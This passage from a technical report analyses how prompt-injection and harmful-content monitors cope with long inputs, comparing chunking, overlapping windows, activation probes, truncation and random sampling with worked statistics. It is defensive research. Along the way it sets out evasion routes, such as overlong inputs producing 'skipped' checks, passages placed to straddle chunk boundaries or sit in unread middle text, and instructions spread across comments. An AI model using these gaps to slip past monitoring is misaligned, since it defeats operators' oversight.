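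Chunking also takes less computation than token counts suggest. In ordinary attention, a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons between tokens. Cutting the forum page into 64 chunks reduces the comparisons by a factor of 64. The system can also process the chunks in parallel, which shortens the wait.

### How false alarms add up

Each chunk gives the monitor another chance to be wrong. Suppose it flags a harmless chunk with probability f, and the verdicts on the n chunks of a page are independent. The chance that it flags none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the false-alarm rate for the page is:

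page rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 64 chunks and a 1% rate per chunk, the page rate is 47%. The formula also works in reverse. To keep the page rate at a chosen level a, the operator needs:

f = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/n)

For a page rate of 1% and 64 chunks, f is about 0.016%, or one false alarm in 6,400 harmless chunks.

False alarms also inflate recall. If the monitor flags the chunk with the target passage 80% of the time and each of the other 63 chunks 1% of the time, it flags at least one chunk on 89% of pages. The extra 9 points are pages where the monitor missed the passage but flagged something harmless. A system that blocks the whole page would still stop the passage in those cases, but one that removes only the flagged chunk would let it through.

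Monitors' false-alarm rates are far above 0.016%. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a larger successor to their earlier benchmark, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues tested current models on harmless web pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of the pages and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 4%. A small detector they trained on injected pages and clean copies of the same pages flagged 1.4% to 7.4%, depending on the page format. Rates per chunk may be lower, because a chunk contains less text that could cause a false alarm than a page does, but they would have to be many times lower to reach 0.016%.

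### Chunks of one page are not independent

The chunks of a page usually share a topic and style, and often an author. A forum thread about computer security may quote attacks in many comments, and a monitor that wrongly flags one of these comments is likely to flag others.

This clustering reduces the number of pages with false alarms. In an extreme case, the monitor flags every chunk of 1% of harmless pages and no chunks of the rest. The false alarm rate is then 1% per chunk and 1% per page, however many chunks each page has. The formula therefore overestimates the rate per page when false alarms cluster.

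In Chen and colleagues' results, the false-alarm rate grew more slowly than the formula predicts. With 512-word chunks, the average rate rose from 14% for one chunk to 22% for eight and 35% for 64. If the later chunks had added alarms independently at the same rate as the first few, the average for 64 chunks would have been about 64%. Part of the difference could come from averaging six guardrails with very different rates, since those that raise the most false alarms soon have few harmless inputs left to flag.

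The formula fits well when the pieces are unrelated. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested an injection detector that scores overlapping 15-word pieces and uses the highest score. The harmless documents were slices of a large pool of emails, so a long document could contain several unrelated messages. At a fixed threshold, the detector flagged 31% of harmless 100-word documents. If a 500-word document is treated as five independent 100-word ones, the formula predicts 84%, and the measured rate was 86%. At 2,000 words, the detector flagged every harmless document.

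A forum page with many authors and one topic probably falls between these cases. The operator can set the threshold using whole pages, without knowing how strongly their chunks are related. For each of, say, 1,000 harmless pages, the system records the highest score of any chunk. A threshold that only 10 of those scores exceed will flag about 1% of harmless pages. Longer pages need a higher threshold, so the operator has to repeat the procedure for several ranges of page length.

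A threshold chosen on whole pages would not keep the same false-alarm rate on chunks of those pages. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) examined this problem in detectors of AI-written text. In its mathematical model, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate on long texts had a 12.2% rate on texts a quarter as long, because scores vary more when they are based on fewer words. On real texts, the effect depended on the detector. A threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200-token texts gave a 29% rate on 10-token texts with one detector and 1% with another.

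### What a stricter threshold costs

How much recall the operator loses by raising the threshold depends on how well the scores separate harmful chunks from harmless ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. A 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the average harmless score, and a 0.016% rate puts it at 3.6. The table shows the effect on two imaginary monitors.

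| Monitor | Recall at f = 1% | Recall at f = 0.016% |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate separation | 80% | 33% |
| Strong separation | 98% | 78% |

Under these assumptions, chunking improves recall at the same page rate only if it increases the separation between harmful and harmless scores by more than 1.3 standard deviations. Otherwise, the stricter threshold reduces recall more than removing dilution increases it. The threshold rises slowly with the number of chunks, from 3.0 standard deviations for 8 chunks to 3.6 for 64 and 4.1 for 512. Doubling the length of a page that already has many chunks therefore reduces recall only slightly.

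A detector that separates harmful from harmless text very well can use the stricter threshold and still catch most harmful text. When Szczepaniak and colleagues chose a threshold high enough to flag none of their 500 harmless 2,000-word documents, their detector still caught 97% of the injected ones. They had trained it for this one kind of injection, and the test injections came from the same generator as the training examples. A general monitor would probably lose more detections at such a strict threshold.

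The evidence on general injection detectors is less favourable. Liu, Jia and colleagues cut the long documents in their test into segments and ran their nine detectors under the same any-chunk rule. Smaller segments reduced misses but increased false alarms, and no detector balanced the two well at any segment size. Dilution is therefore not the only problem for most of these detectors, which separate injections from ordinary text poorly even when the text is short.

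### Cutting at natural boundaries

A system can also divide a page into its existing parts. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted elements such as comments and forms from web pages and gave each one separately to several detectors, including the original *BrowseSafe* monitor. Some of the pages came from Reddit and the software site GitLab, so they resemble the forum page. The harmless pages averaged about 30 elements.

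Reading the elements of these pages separately, rather than each page whole, reduced the share of injections the *BrowseSafe* monitor missed from 7% to zero but raised the share of harmless pages it flagged from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the verdicts are independent, 1.8% per page corresponds to about 0.06% per element, so a harmless page with 64 elements would have about a 4% chance of being flagged. This estimate is rough because the 1.8% is only four of the 221 harmless pages.

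PromptArmor, an injection detector that prompts a language model, had a similar trade-off on the same pages. Its misses fell from 8% to 5%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 9.5%. These injections were explicit instructions in comments and similar posts, so a monitor can recognise them without the rest of the page. When the *BrowseSafe* monitor read page elements one at a time, it still missed 71% of a different kind of attack, which added deceptive forms and duplicate elements.

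### What a chunk leaves out

Harmless text can look harmful when chunking separates it from its context. A forum comment may quote an injection to warn other readers, but the sentence explaining this may be in the previous chunk. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found a similar problem when it used word lists to look for abuse in chat messages. The lists flagged books, fiction and code that users had pasted into long messages. A rule that allowed for such context removed 22% to 25% of the flags for sexual content, profanity, insults and threats.

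The language models that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested also flagged too many sentences as harmful when judging them one at a time. When Llama 3 judged lists that mixed harmful and harmless sentences, it flagged closer to the correct proportion, perhaps because the harmless sentences gave it a basis for comparison, but its recall was lower. Very small chunks therefore risk false alarms, even when the operator can afford them.

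A harmful instruction can also be spread over several distant comments, none of which a monitor would flag on its own. The any-chunk rule can't detect such an instruction because it combines only the chunks' verdicts, not their text. Every harmful passage in the main set of Chen and colleagues' test was continuous, so that set shows chunking at its best. In general question answering, *ChunkRank* (2026) found that cutting documents into 256-token pieces separated facts that the model had to combine to answer a question.

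Wang, Liu and colleagues tested their own monitor, a prompted GPT-4o that checks whether an element fits the page it appears on. Without the page, it missed 50% of the attacks that used deceptive forms and duplicate elements, up from 1%, and its false-alarm rate on ordinary pages rose from 1% to 55%. This is close to a worst case, because some of the checks make no sense without the page. For example, a monitor can't tell that a form duplicates another if it sees only one of them.

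### Giving the monitor its context back

The user's task is the easiest context to add because it is short, comes from a trusted source and is the same for every chunk. If the user asked for a summary of a discussion, a monitor that is given this request is more likely to recognise that an instruction to send an email is unrelated to it. But the task doesn't show that a comment is quoting someone else.

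A summary of the page could supply that information, but the summarising model reads the same untrusted text and may repeat its author's misleading claims. A summary can also omit the harmful passage, so adding the summary to the raw chunk is safer than replacing the chunk with it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues add a shortened version of the page instead. Their system removes scripts, menus and other repeated material. When it checks a comment, it keeps only the main post and the chain of replies that contains the comment. On pages with deceptive forms and duplicate elements, shortening the page cut the number of tokens by a factor of 11 and processing time by a factor of 6. The monitor missed 1.2% of the attacks with the shortened page and 1.4% with the full one, so the removed material did not appear to help detection.

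Any context added to a chunk dilutes the target passage somewhat. A 200-token summary lowers the passage's share of the monitor's input from about 10% to 7%, and 2,000 tokens of surrounding discussion lower it to 2%. Across 64 chunks, the summary adds 12,800 tokens and the discussion adds 128,000, nearly four times the length of the page. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that harmless Wikipedia documents pushed guardrails' verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms on harmless requests but also made the guardrails miss unsafe content. An operator should therefore test any added context on both harmful and harmless inputs.

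### A second reading

The system can also add surrounding text only for the few chunks that need it. A fast monitor reads every chunk, and a stronger one rereads each flagged chunk in context. Suppose the fast monitor flags 47% of harmless pages and the stronger one clears 95% of those. Then only 2.4% of harmless pages remain blocked. If the stronger monitor also wrongly clears 10% of the target passages that the fast one caught, recall falls from 80% to 72%. Anthropic's two-stage monitor for Claude Code, described earlier, had the same kind of trade-off.

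The fast monitor's confidence can help decide which chunks to pass to the next monitor. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guardrail with an error rate of 17.2% over all cases. When it passed on the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the other half was 5.5%. The gain for the whole system depends on how well the next monitor handles the harder cases it receives.

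The second reading should not let the same weak guardrail read the whole page and cancel flags. The six guardrails flagged only 29% of harmful 32,768-word inputs when they read them whole, so they would cancel most of the correct flags. Chen and colleagues' procedure avoids this because its reading of the whole input can add a flag but never remove one.

Adding a reading of the whole page, which can flag pages that the chunk readings missed, is also the only one of these remedies that can catch an instruction spread across distant comments. It requires a model that works well on long inputs, and that model must read every page, including those on which no single chunk looks suspicious. It also adds false alarms. If the chunk readings wrongly flag 1% of harmless pages and the whole-page reading wrongly flags another 4%, the operator loses about 5% of harmless pages.

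## When are overlapping windows worth their cost?

Chunking can split the target passage, leaving the start of an instruction in one chunk and the rest in the next. The monitor then scores two fragments, and neither may look harmful by itself. Overlapping windows prevent this by having the monitor score some of the text twice. A window is a fixed-length stretch of text that the monitor scores. The stride is the distance between the starts of successive windows, so a stride equal to the window length produces chunks with no overlap.

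### How often a boundary cuts the passage

Let W be the chunk length and L the passage length, both in tokens, with L no greater than W. Suppose the passage is equally likely to start at any of the W places in a chunk. It fits if it starts at one of the first W − L + 1 places, and a boundary cuts it if it starts at any of the other L − 1. Therefore:

chance of a cut = (L − 1) / W

With 512-token chunks, the chance that a chunk boundary splits the 50-token passage is 49/512, or 9.6%. It rises to 38% with 128-token chunks and 77% with 64-token chunks.

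Cutting a harmful passage in two doesn't always make the monitor miss it. The larger piece has at least 25 tokens, about 5% of a 512-token chunk. In the earlier attention example, a 25-token piece would get 51% of the attention, compared with 68% for the whole passage. The loss of meaning is probably a bigger problem. For example, an instruction to forward some emails looks less suspicious when the outside address is in the next chunk.

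The chance that a passage is cut also limits how much overlap can help. Suppose 10% of passages are cut, and a monitor flags 80% of the passages that lie whole in a chunk. Its overall recall would be 72% if it missed every cut passage and 76% if it flagged 40% of them. Overlap could therefore raise recall by at most 8 points, to 80%.

This calculation assumes the passage's position is random. An author who controlled the whole page and knew where the operator divides it could make the passage much more likely to be split. Starting the first chunk at a random point would bring the chance back to 9.6%, but only overlap can reduce it to zero.

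### What overlap guarantees

Suppose a new window starts every S tokens. Wherever the passage begins, some window began at most S − 1 tokens earlier. The passage then ends at most S − 1 + L tokens into that window, so it fits if S − 1 + L is no more than W. This gives:

longest passage certain to fit = W − S + 1

The monitor reads about W/S times as many tokens as it would with chunks. The table shows this for the forum page with 512-token windows, where the last window ends at the end of the page.

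| Stride | Windows | Reading cost | Longest passage certain to fit | Chance of cutting 100 tokens | Chance of cutting 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (no overlap) | 64 | 1.0× | 1 token | 19% | 58% |
| 463 | 71 | 1.1× | 50 tokens | 11% | 54% |
| 256 | 127 | 2.0× | 257 tokens | 0% | 17% |
| 128 | 253 | 4.0× | 385 tokens | 0% | 0% |

A stride of 463 tokens is the longest that always keeps the 50-token passage whole within one window, and it adds only seven windows. A stride of 256 keeps much longer passages whole but doubles the amount of text the monitor reads.

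Overlap adds more reading when the windows are short. Making sure that any 50-token passage fits whole inside at least one window multiplies the number of tokens the monitor reads by 1.02 with 2,048-token windows, 1.6 with 128-token windows and 4.3 with 64-token windows. Very short windows reduce dilution the most, so an operator has to weigh that benefit against the extra reading.

If the passage is longer than the operator planned for, it may still fit by luck. The chance of a cut is then:

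chance of a cut = (L − (W − S + 1)) / S

With a stride of 463, a 100-token passage has an 11% chance of being cut. Even then, one window contains at least 75 of its tokens, compared with a minimum of 50 without overlap. That may be enough to recognise a threat, but not an instruction that looks harmful only as a whole. A 600-token passage can't fit in a 512-token window at any stride, and overlap doesn't help detect an instruction spread across distant comments.

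A passage can also fit entirely within a window but sit so close to the edge that its context is cut off. *Toward General Semantic Chunking* (2026) describes a model that divides long documents into topics. Its windows overlap by about 10% because predictions near an edge can be unstable when the model has too little surrounding text. An operator who wants 50 tokens of context on each side of a 50-token passage needs all 150 tokens to fit in one window. That requires a stride of 363 tokens, so the monitor processes 1.4 times as many tokens as it would without overlap.

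The topic model averages its predictions where windows overlap. This would be a poor rule for a monitor, because the low score of a window containing only a fragment of a harmful passage would pull down the high score of a window containing all of it. Flagging the page if any window scores as harmful avoids this problem.

Extra windows also add false alarms, but going from 64 windows to 71 makes little difference. With 127 windows, a page-level false-alarm rate of 1% would rise to about 2% if the errors were independent. The real increase should be smaller, because neighbouring windows share half their text and will often cause the same false alarm. An operator who sets the threshold on whole harmless pages, as described for chunks, should use the same stride as in live use.

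### Tests of overlap in document search

Chen and colleagues tested guardrails only with non-overlapping chunks. Estimated recall rose as the chunks shrank, even though shorter chunks split more passages. Extra false alarms explain part of that rise, so the result is only weak evidence that splitting passages causes few misses.

Most direct tests of overlap come from document search and question answering, and they offer little support for using it. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (2026) found no measurable benefit from overlap. A 20% overlap produced 1.25 times as many chunks, matching the W/S formula.

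In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026), overlaps of about 10% and 20% increased the text processed by 10% to 26%. In English, the search system found 3.0 percentage points less of the relevant evidence with the smaller overlap and 3.9 points less with the larger one, but only the 3.9-point loss was clearly larger than chance. In Chinese, it found about as much as it did without overlap.

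*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) tested a 1,000-token overlap on tasks with 128,000-token inputs, split into chunks of 4,000 or 16,000 tokens. None of the eight scores improved by more than 0.01, and one fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

The results in *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) were more erratic. With 1,024-token chunks, a 256-token overlap lowered the score for finding a hidden passkey in long documents from 90 to 47. A 512-token overlap raised it to 94 but nearly doubled the running time, from 43 to 80 minutes.

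These results don't transfer directly to monitors. A search system usually passes on a limited amount of text, so duplicated text can crowd out something useful. *Chunk Recomputation* gives this as a likely reason for its losses. A monitor reads every window, so duplicates don't crowd anything out. Some of the chunks were also so long that their boundaries would rarely split a passage. With 4,096-token chunks, a boundary splits a 50-token passage only 1.2% of the time.

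For a monitor that reads text, an overlap just long enough to hold the expected harmful passage is therefore a reasonable precaution at about 10% extra compute, even without a direct test. Doubling the compute is harder to justify unless the operator expects harmful passages longer than about 200 tokens. Where a page has a clear structure, cutting between comments keeps short comments whole without any overlap.

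### Windows over an activation probe

A text monitor needs much more compute when windows overlap, because it has to process the shared text again in each window. An activation probe reuses the assistant's activations, so the stride can be a single token with almost no extra compute.

The windows can also be much shorter than the passage. A text monitor given ten tokens would have only a fragment to judge, but a token's activations also contain information about the text before it. That information may be weaker in a long input, because the assistant's own attention can be diluted.

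Besides the plain mean described earlier, Kramár and colleagues tested several other aggregation rules. In the formulas below, vⱼ is the probe's score for token j, and aⱼ is the positive weight the probe assigns to that token.

attention-weighted mean = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

maximum = the largest of v₁, v₂, …, vₙ

maximum of rolling means = the largest attention-weighted mean of any M consecutive tokens

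The rolling rule used windows of 10 tokens. All of these probes except the plain mean first pass the activations through a small neural network. They then apply their rule in several parallel heads, each with its own learned weights, and add up the results.

The next table extends the earlier example. Each token of the passage scores +10, each token of filler scores −1, and the probe flags anything above zero. The harmless page contains one misleading word that scores +8. The attention-weighted rule gives the passage and the misleading word 20 times the weight of filler, while the rolling rule weights all tokens in a window equally.

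| Rule | Forum page with the passage | Harmless page with one misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Attention-weighted mean | −0.67 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | +10 | +8 |
| Maximum of 10-token means | +10 | −0.1 |

Both averages over the whole page miss the passage. The maximum catches it but also flags the harmless page. Only the rolling rule gets both pages right, because the passage fills a whole window and the misleading word does not.

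### Attacks hidden in very long prompts

To test these rules on long inputs, Kramár and colleagues built harmless prompts by adding related code before or after ordinary coding requests. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly 30 times the length of the forum page. They built long attacks in a similar way, putting a request for help with a cyberattack at the start, at the end or just before the last collection of code. They did not report results by position, so the test shows the effect of long inputs in general but not whether monitors miss more attacks in the middle.

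The team trained all but one of the probes only on short inputs. It also chose each probe's threshold on short inputs, weighting misses less than false alarms on ordinary traffic. The table includes three prompted language models for comparison.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 10% |
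| Linear probe, highest moving average | 2% | 14% | 11% |
| Maximum probe | 0.4% | 8% | 15% |
| Maximum probe with 20 heads | 0% | 82% | 10% |
| Attention probe switched to the maximum | 0% | 44% | 8% |
| Rolling-mean probe | 3% | 1.2% | 9% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 0.2% | 16% |

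The mean and attention probes did reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. The attention probe had learned which tokens mattered in short texts, but its weights didn't prevent dilution in long prompts, where the small weights of hundreds of thousands of other tokens added up.

Two of the maximum-based probes caught every long attack but flagged 44% and 82% of the long harmless prompts. They flagged less than 2% of short ordinary prompts. This is probably because a prompt of 900,000 tokens has far more chances to contain one very high score, just as having more chunks creates more chances for a false alarm.

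Some maximum-based probes did not fail this way. When the team trained a probe with the rolling rule and then switched it to the maximum, it missed 1.7% of the long attacks and flagged 1.8% of the long harmless prompts. But its results varied widely between training runs, so the team chose the rolling-mean probe for further experiments. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs, also produced rules resembling the maximum after trying about 2,500 designs. Its best probe missed 4.8% of the long attacks and flagged 1.7% of the long harmless prompts.

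The rolling-mean probe's 3% miss rate depends on its threshold. When the team gave misses one fifth as much weight in choosing the threshold, the probe missed 10% of the long attacks and flagged 0.4% of the long harmless prompts. Even at the original threshold, it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of those a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of these, respectively.

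### Language models, long training and cascades

Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three language models, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. Flash and Pro missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones, although the underlying requests differed. An operator who picks the smallest model to save money may therefore miss many attacks in long inputs, even if the model performs well on short ones.

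The rolling-mean probe missed fewer long attacks than any of the language models. But its weighted error over all nine test sets was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, 2.2% for Pro and 3.7% for Flash-Lite. On this measure, the claim that probes outperform language models holds only for Flash-Lite. The probe's main advantage over Flash and Pro is its lower cost.

Training on long inputs also cut the attention probe's miss rate from 88% to 1.3%. But it took 22 times the computing resources, largely because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory and the system had to keep moving them in and out. An operator needs these extra resources only to train the probe, not to check each page. Training should also take far fewer resources with inputs the size of the forum page, which produce less than one twenty-fifth as many activations.

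The cascade described earlier, in which the probe passes uncertain cases to Flash, cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Its first stage must work on long inputs, because the mean probe could judge most long attacks harmless and never pass them to Flash.

### How long should a probe's window be?

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of window length. Their probe monitors conversations with Anthropic's Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In training, it averages token scores over a sliding window. They tested it on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get past Claude's safeguards, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats.

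Windows of about 16 tokens worked best. More attacks succeeded with no averaging or with much longer windows. The earlier example, in which filler scores −1 per token, suggests why. A single misleading token must score above M − 1 to raise the average of M tokens above zero, which means above 15 in a 16-token window but only above zero with no averaging. But longer windows dilute short evidence. An eight-token phrase that scores +10 per token gives an average of +4.5 in a 16-token window and −0.12 in a 100-token window.

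Cunningham and colleagues shortened their test conversations to at most 20,000 tokens, so the best window for much longer inputs could differ. When the probe is in use, they replace the window with a moving average that gradually gives older tokens less weight, so the system has to store only one number between tokens. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to a language-model monitor, and the combined system flagged 0.05%.

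Short windows are better suited to harmful content concentrated in one place, such as a two-sentence injection, than to a gradual change in a conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* introduced the rolling rule with 40-token windows, but in its tests the rule generally did worse than rules that used the whole text. The task was to judge whether a conversation could have serious consequences, which often depended on the whole conversation. The rolling and maximum rules nearly matched the others on one set of medical conversations, perhaps because specific words mattered more there.

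Even with averaging, technical vocabulary can cause false alarms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues found that probes often flagged harmless scientific conversations because of a few sensitive terms. They trained a probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that one high window counted for less, and penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the two changes together raised recall by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes.

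Most of that gain may come from what the probe learns, because the eight windows are not independent evidence. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token raises the averages of 16 windows. In the chemical-weapons tests, averaging eight windows without the penalty improved the main score from 79 to 81 on a Llama model, which is within the variation between training runs.

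He and colleagues still found more errors in long harmless conversations full of technical terms. Their weapons-related test conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the forum page. A long forum thread about computer security would therefore be a harder test of the false-alarm rate than any of these conversations.

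## Is it safe to read only the beginning and the end?

With chunks or overlapping windows, the monitor must read the whole page. Head-plus-tail reading takes much less compute because the monitor reads only the beginning and the end. On the forum page, an operator could take 256 tokens from each end and run the monitor once instead of 64 times.

### A method for reviews and news articles

Reading only the beginning and end is a method from research on classifying documents. BERT, the 2018 model whose design PromptGuard-2 follows, accepts at most 512 tokens, including two required markers. In *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019), Sun, Qiu and colleagues therefore had to choose which 510 tokens of a longer text to keep. They reasoned that the key information in an article is usually at its beginning and end.

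The table shows the share of test documents that each of six methods misclassified. Three methods cut the text, and the other three read all of it in pieces and combined the results.

| What BERT read | Film reviews (positive or negative) | Chinese news (six topics) |
|---|---|---|
| First 510 tokens | 5.63% | 2.58% |
| Last 510 tokens | 5.44% | 3.17% |
| First 128 and last 382 tokens | 5.42% | 2.43% |
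| All pieces, averaged | 5.89% | 2.83% |
| All pieces, maximum | 5.71% | 2.47% |
| All pieces, with learned weights | 5.49% | 2.65% |

Keeping both ends gave the lowest error on both collections, but the margins were small. On the news articles, it made about two fewer mistakes in 6,000 than taking the maximum over all pieces. Most texts in both collections needed no cutting, since only 13% of the film reviews and 46% of the news articles exceeded 512 tokens.

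*DocBERT* (2019), published a month earlier, was less favourable to truncation. When BERT was limited to 256 tokens of each film review, its accuracy fell below that of a much smaller network of an older type. Accuracy on Reuters news stories fell only slightly, possibly because the stories were shorter. The paper concludes that any truncation harms document classification, though by differing amounts.

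Head-plus-tail reading suits these tasks because the label describes the whole document. A positive film review usually contains many positive remarks, so a classifier can miss most of them and still get the answer right. Suppose m remarks in random places would each reveal the label, and the classifier reads a share c of the text. Then, roughly:

chance of reading at least one = 1 − (1 − c)^m

If the classifier reads a third of the review, it has a 98% chance of seeing at least one such remark when there are ten, but only a 33% chance when there is one. A page with a single prompt injection is like the review with one remark. Two sentences are enough to make the whole page dangerous, and harmless text at the beginning and end is no evidence that the middle is harmless.

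### How much of the forum page the monitor would read

A 50-token passage can start at 32,719 places on the forum page. It lies entirely within the first 256 tokens for 207 of these and entirely within the last 256 for another 207, so if its position is random:

chance of reading the whole passage = 414 / 32,719 = 1.3%

The monitor reads the whole passage in 1.3% of cases, part of it in 0.3%, and none of it in 98.4%. If it flags 80% of the passages it reads whole, its recall on such pages is about 1%. Reading more tokens from one end and fewer from the other doesn't help, and with the split that Sun and colleagues used, the monitor still reads the whole passage in 1.3% of cases.

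The next table applies the same calculation to the typical page lengths given earlier.

| Input | Length in tokens | Share the monitor reads | Chance of reading the whole passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average web page | 2,500 | 20% | 17% |
| Large documentation page | 25,000 | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Forum page | 32,768 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Research paper in PDF | 125,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Real passages aren't placed at random, which can make the result worse. For example, the first and last few hundred tokens of a web page may be menus and legal notices, and a monitor that reads only those tokens would miss all the comments.

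Many guardrails have better recall at the ends of an input, but they can't catch anything in text they don't read, so this is no reason to skip the middle. Some assistants are more likely to follow an instruction near the end, but that doesn't make skipping the middle much safer, because the monitor would stop none of the instructions there.

### What current products do with overlong inputs

Three current products each handle text above their limit differently, and none of their developers recommends reading only the two ends.

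Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives PromptGuard-2's limit as 512 tokens and recommends that callers split a longer prompt into segments and scan them in parallel. If an operator doesn't split the prompt, the surrounding software may drop the excess text without a warning.

Microsoft's product rejects text that is too long. In a 2024 preview version, each call could include up to 10,000 characters of user prompt and 10,000 of documents, and anything longer caused an error, according to Microsoft's documentation, *Prompt Shields*. Microsoft still lists overlong text as a cause of errors. TrueFoundry, which makes software that connects applications to language models, gives the same 10,000-character limit. At about four characters per token, that is 2,500 tokens, so the forum page would need 14 calls.

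Whether an error is safe depends on how the operator's software responds to it. AISIX, another product that sits between applications and models, splits long text into pieces of up to 10,000 characters and has Microsoft's service check each piece. By default, it blocks the request if a check fails or times out, according to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*.

Google's Model Armor scans up to 65,536 tokens for prompt injections, twice the length of the forum page. If a longer text triggers the filter, Model Armor reports a match. Otherwise, according to Google Cloud, it reports that it skipped the check, not that it found nothing. It also skips files larger than 4 MB. Its check for malicious links covers only the first 256 links in a text. Developers can check longer text by sending it as a real-time stream, which has no token limit.

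In mid-2025, Model Armor's filter for prompt injections handled 2,000 tokens. The service returned no error for longer inputs, though Google Cloud warned that detection became less accurate above the limit. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* date the "skipped" result to July 2025, when the limit rose to 10,000 tokens. The forum page was still too long until August 2026, when the limit rose again to its present level.

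A "skipped" result protects the assistant only if the operator's software distinguishes it from a clean one. If the software lets through everything without a match, someone can get past the monitor just by making the input long enough. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* describes a related gap, in which Google's Vertex platform can continue without the check when Model Armor is unavailable. A normal answer from the assistant therefore doesn't prove that the check ran, and Promptfoo advises operators to count skipped and failed checks separately from clean verdicts.

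### Reading chunks at random

An operator who can't afford to read everything can at least make the unread part unpredictable. Suppose the system cuts the page into n chunks, draws k of them at random and gives those to the monitor. For a passage that lies within one chunk:

recall = (k / n) × r

Here r is the monitor's recall on a chunk that contains the passage. For r = 80%, the table compares choosing chunks at random with always taking half of them from the beginning of the forum page and half from the end.

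| Chunks read, out of 64 | Random: recall at any position | Fixed: average recall | Fixed: worst-position recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 32 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 64 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Reading random chunks is no better on average than reading only the beginning and the end, but an author who knows the rule can't find a position that the monitor never reads. The system must choose new chunks at random for each page after the page arrives, because an author could learn a fixed selection. It should also vary where the first chunk starts. Otherwise, a passage that crosses a chunk boundary would always be split between two chunks.

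No other rule with the same budget has a better worst case, provided that it chooses chunks without first looking at the text. Let qⱼ be the probability that the monitor reads chunk j. The monitor reads k chunks, so these probabilities add up to k:

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ = k

If a monitor reads k of a page's n chunks, the chunks' chances of being read average k/n, so at least one chunk's chance must be k/n or lower. A rule that reads some chunks more often than that has to read others less often, and an author who knows the rule can put harmful content in those. Choosing chunks uniformly at random gives each one a chance of exactly k/n, the highest possible minimum. The argument doesn't apply to a system that first scans the whole page with a method that uses less compute, because such a system looks at every chunk in some form.

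Drawing chunks evenly is best only if the monitor's recall, r, is the same for every chunk. Suppose half of the 64 chunks contain computer code, on which recall is 40%, and the rest contain ordinary comments, on which it is 80%. If the system draws eight chunks evenly, worst-case recall is 12.5% × 40% = 5%, which occurs when the harmful content is in a code chunk. If it instead reads each code chunk with a probability of 16.7% and each comment chunk with a probability of 8.3%, it still reads eight chunks on average, but recall is 6.7% for both kinds of chunk.

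An operator with a particular reason to check the ends can combine the two methods by always reading the first and last chunks and drawing six of the other 62 at random. Each middle chunk then has a 9.7% chance of being read, down from 12.5% if all eight were drawn at random.

The figure of 80% for r may be too high. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested monitors on public collections of attacks. PromptGuard-2 flagged 37% of the injections hidden in outside content, LlamaGuard flagged 27%, and a Llama model with a simple prompt flagged 7%. Reading only eight of 64 chunks would reduce these figures to 4.7%, 3.4% and 0.9%, although Fomin's texts were not chunks of long pages. When Fomin tested four prompts for the Llama model, recall ranged from 11% to 93%, but the prompt with 93% recall also flagged 19% of harmless texts.

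### When partial reading is good enough

Partial reading saves computation, but it is a poor way to reduce false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate per chunk and independent errors, reading eight chunks instead of 64 cuts the page rate from 47% to 8%, but it also cuts recall from 80% to 10%. Raising the threshold and reading every chunk works much better. In the earlier example of a monitor with moderate separation, reading all 64 chunks at a page rate of 1% still gave 33% recall. Reading eight chunks can't give more than 12.5%, even with a perfect monitor.

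Reading all of the text may also take less computing time than it seems. PromptGuard-2 took 0.19 seconds per reading in the browser tests described earlier. At that speed, 64 readings would take about 12 seconds in sequence and much less in parallel. An operator should check this time before deciding to leave text unread.

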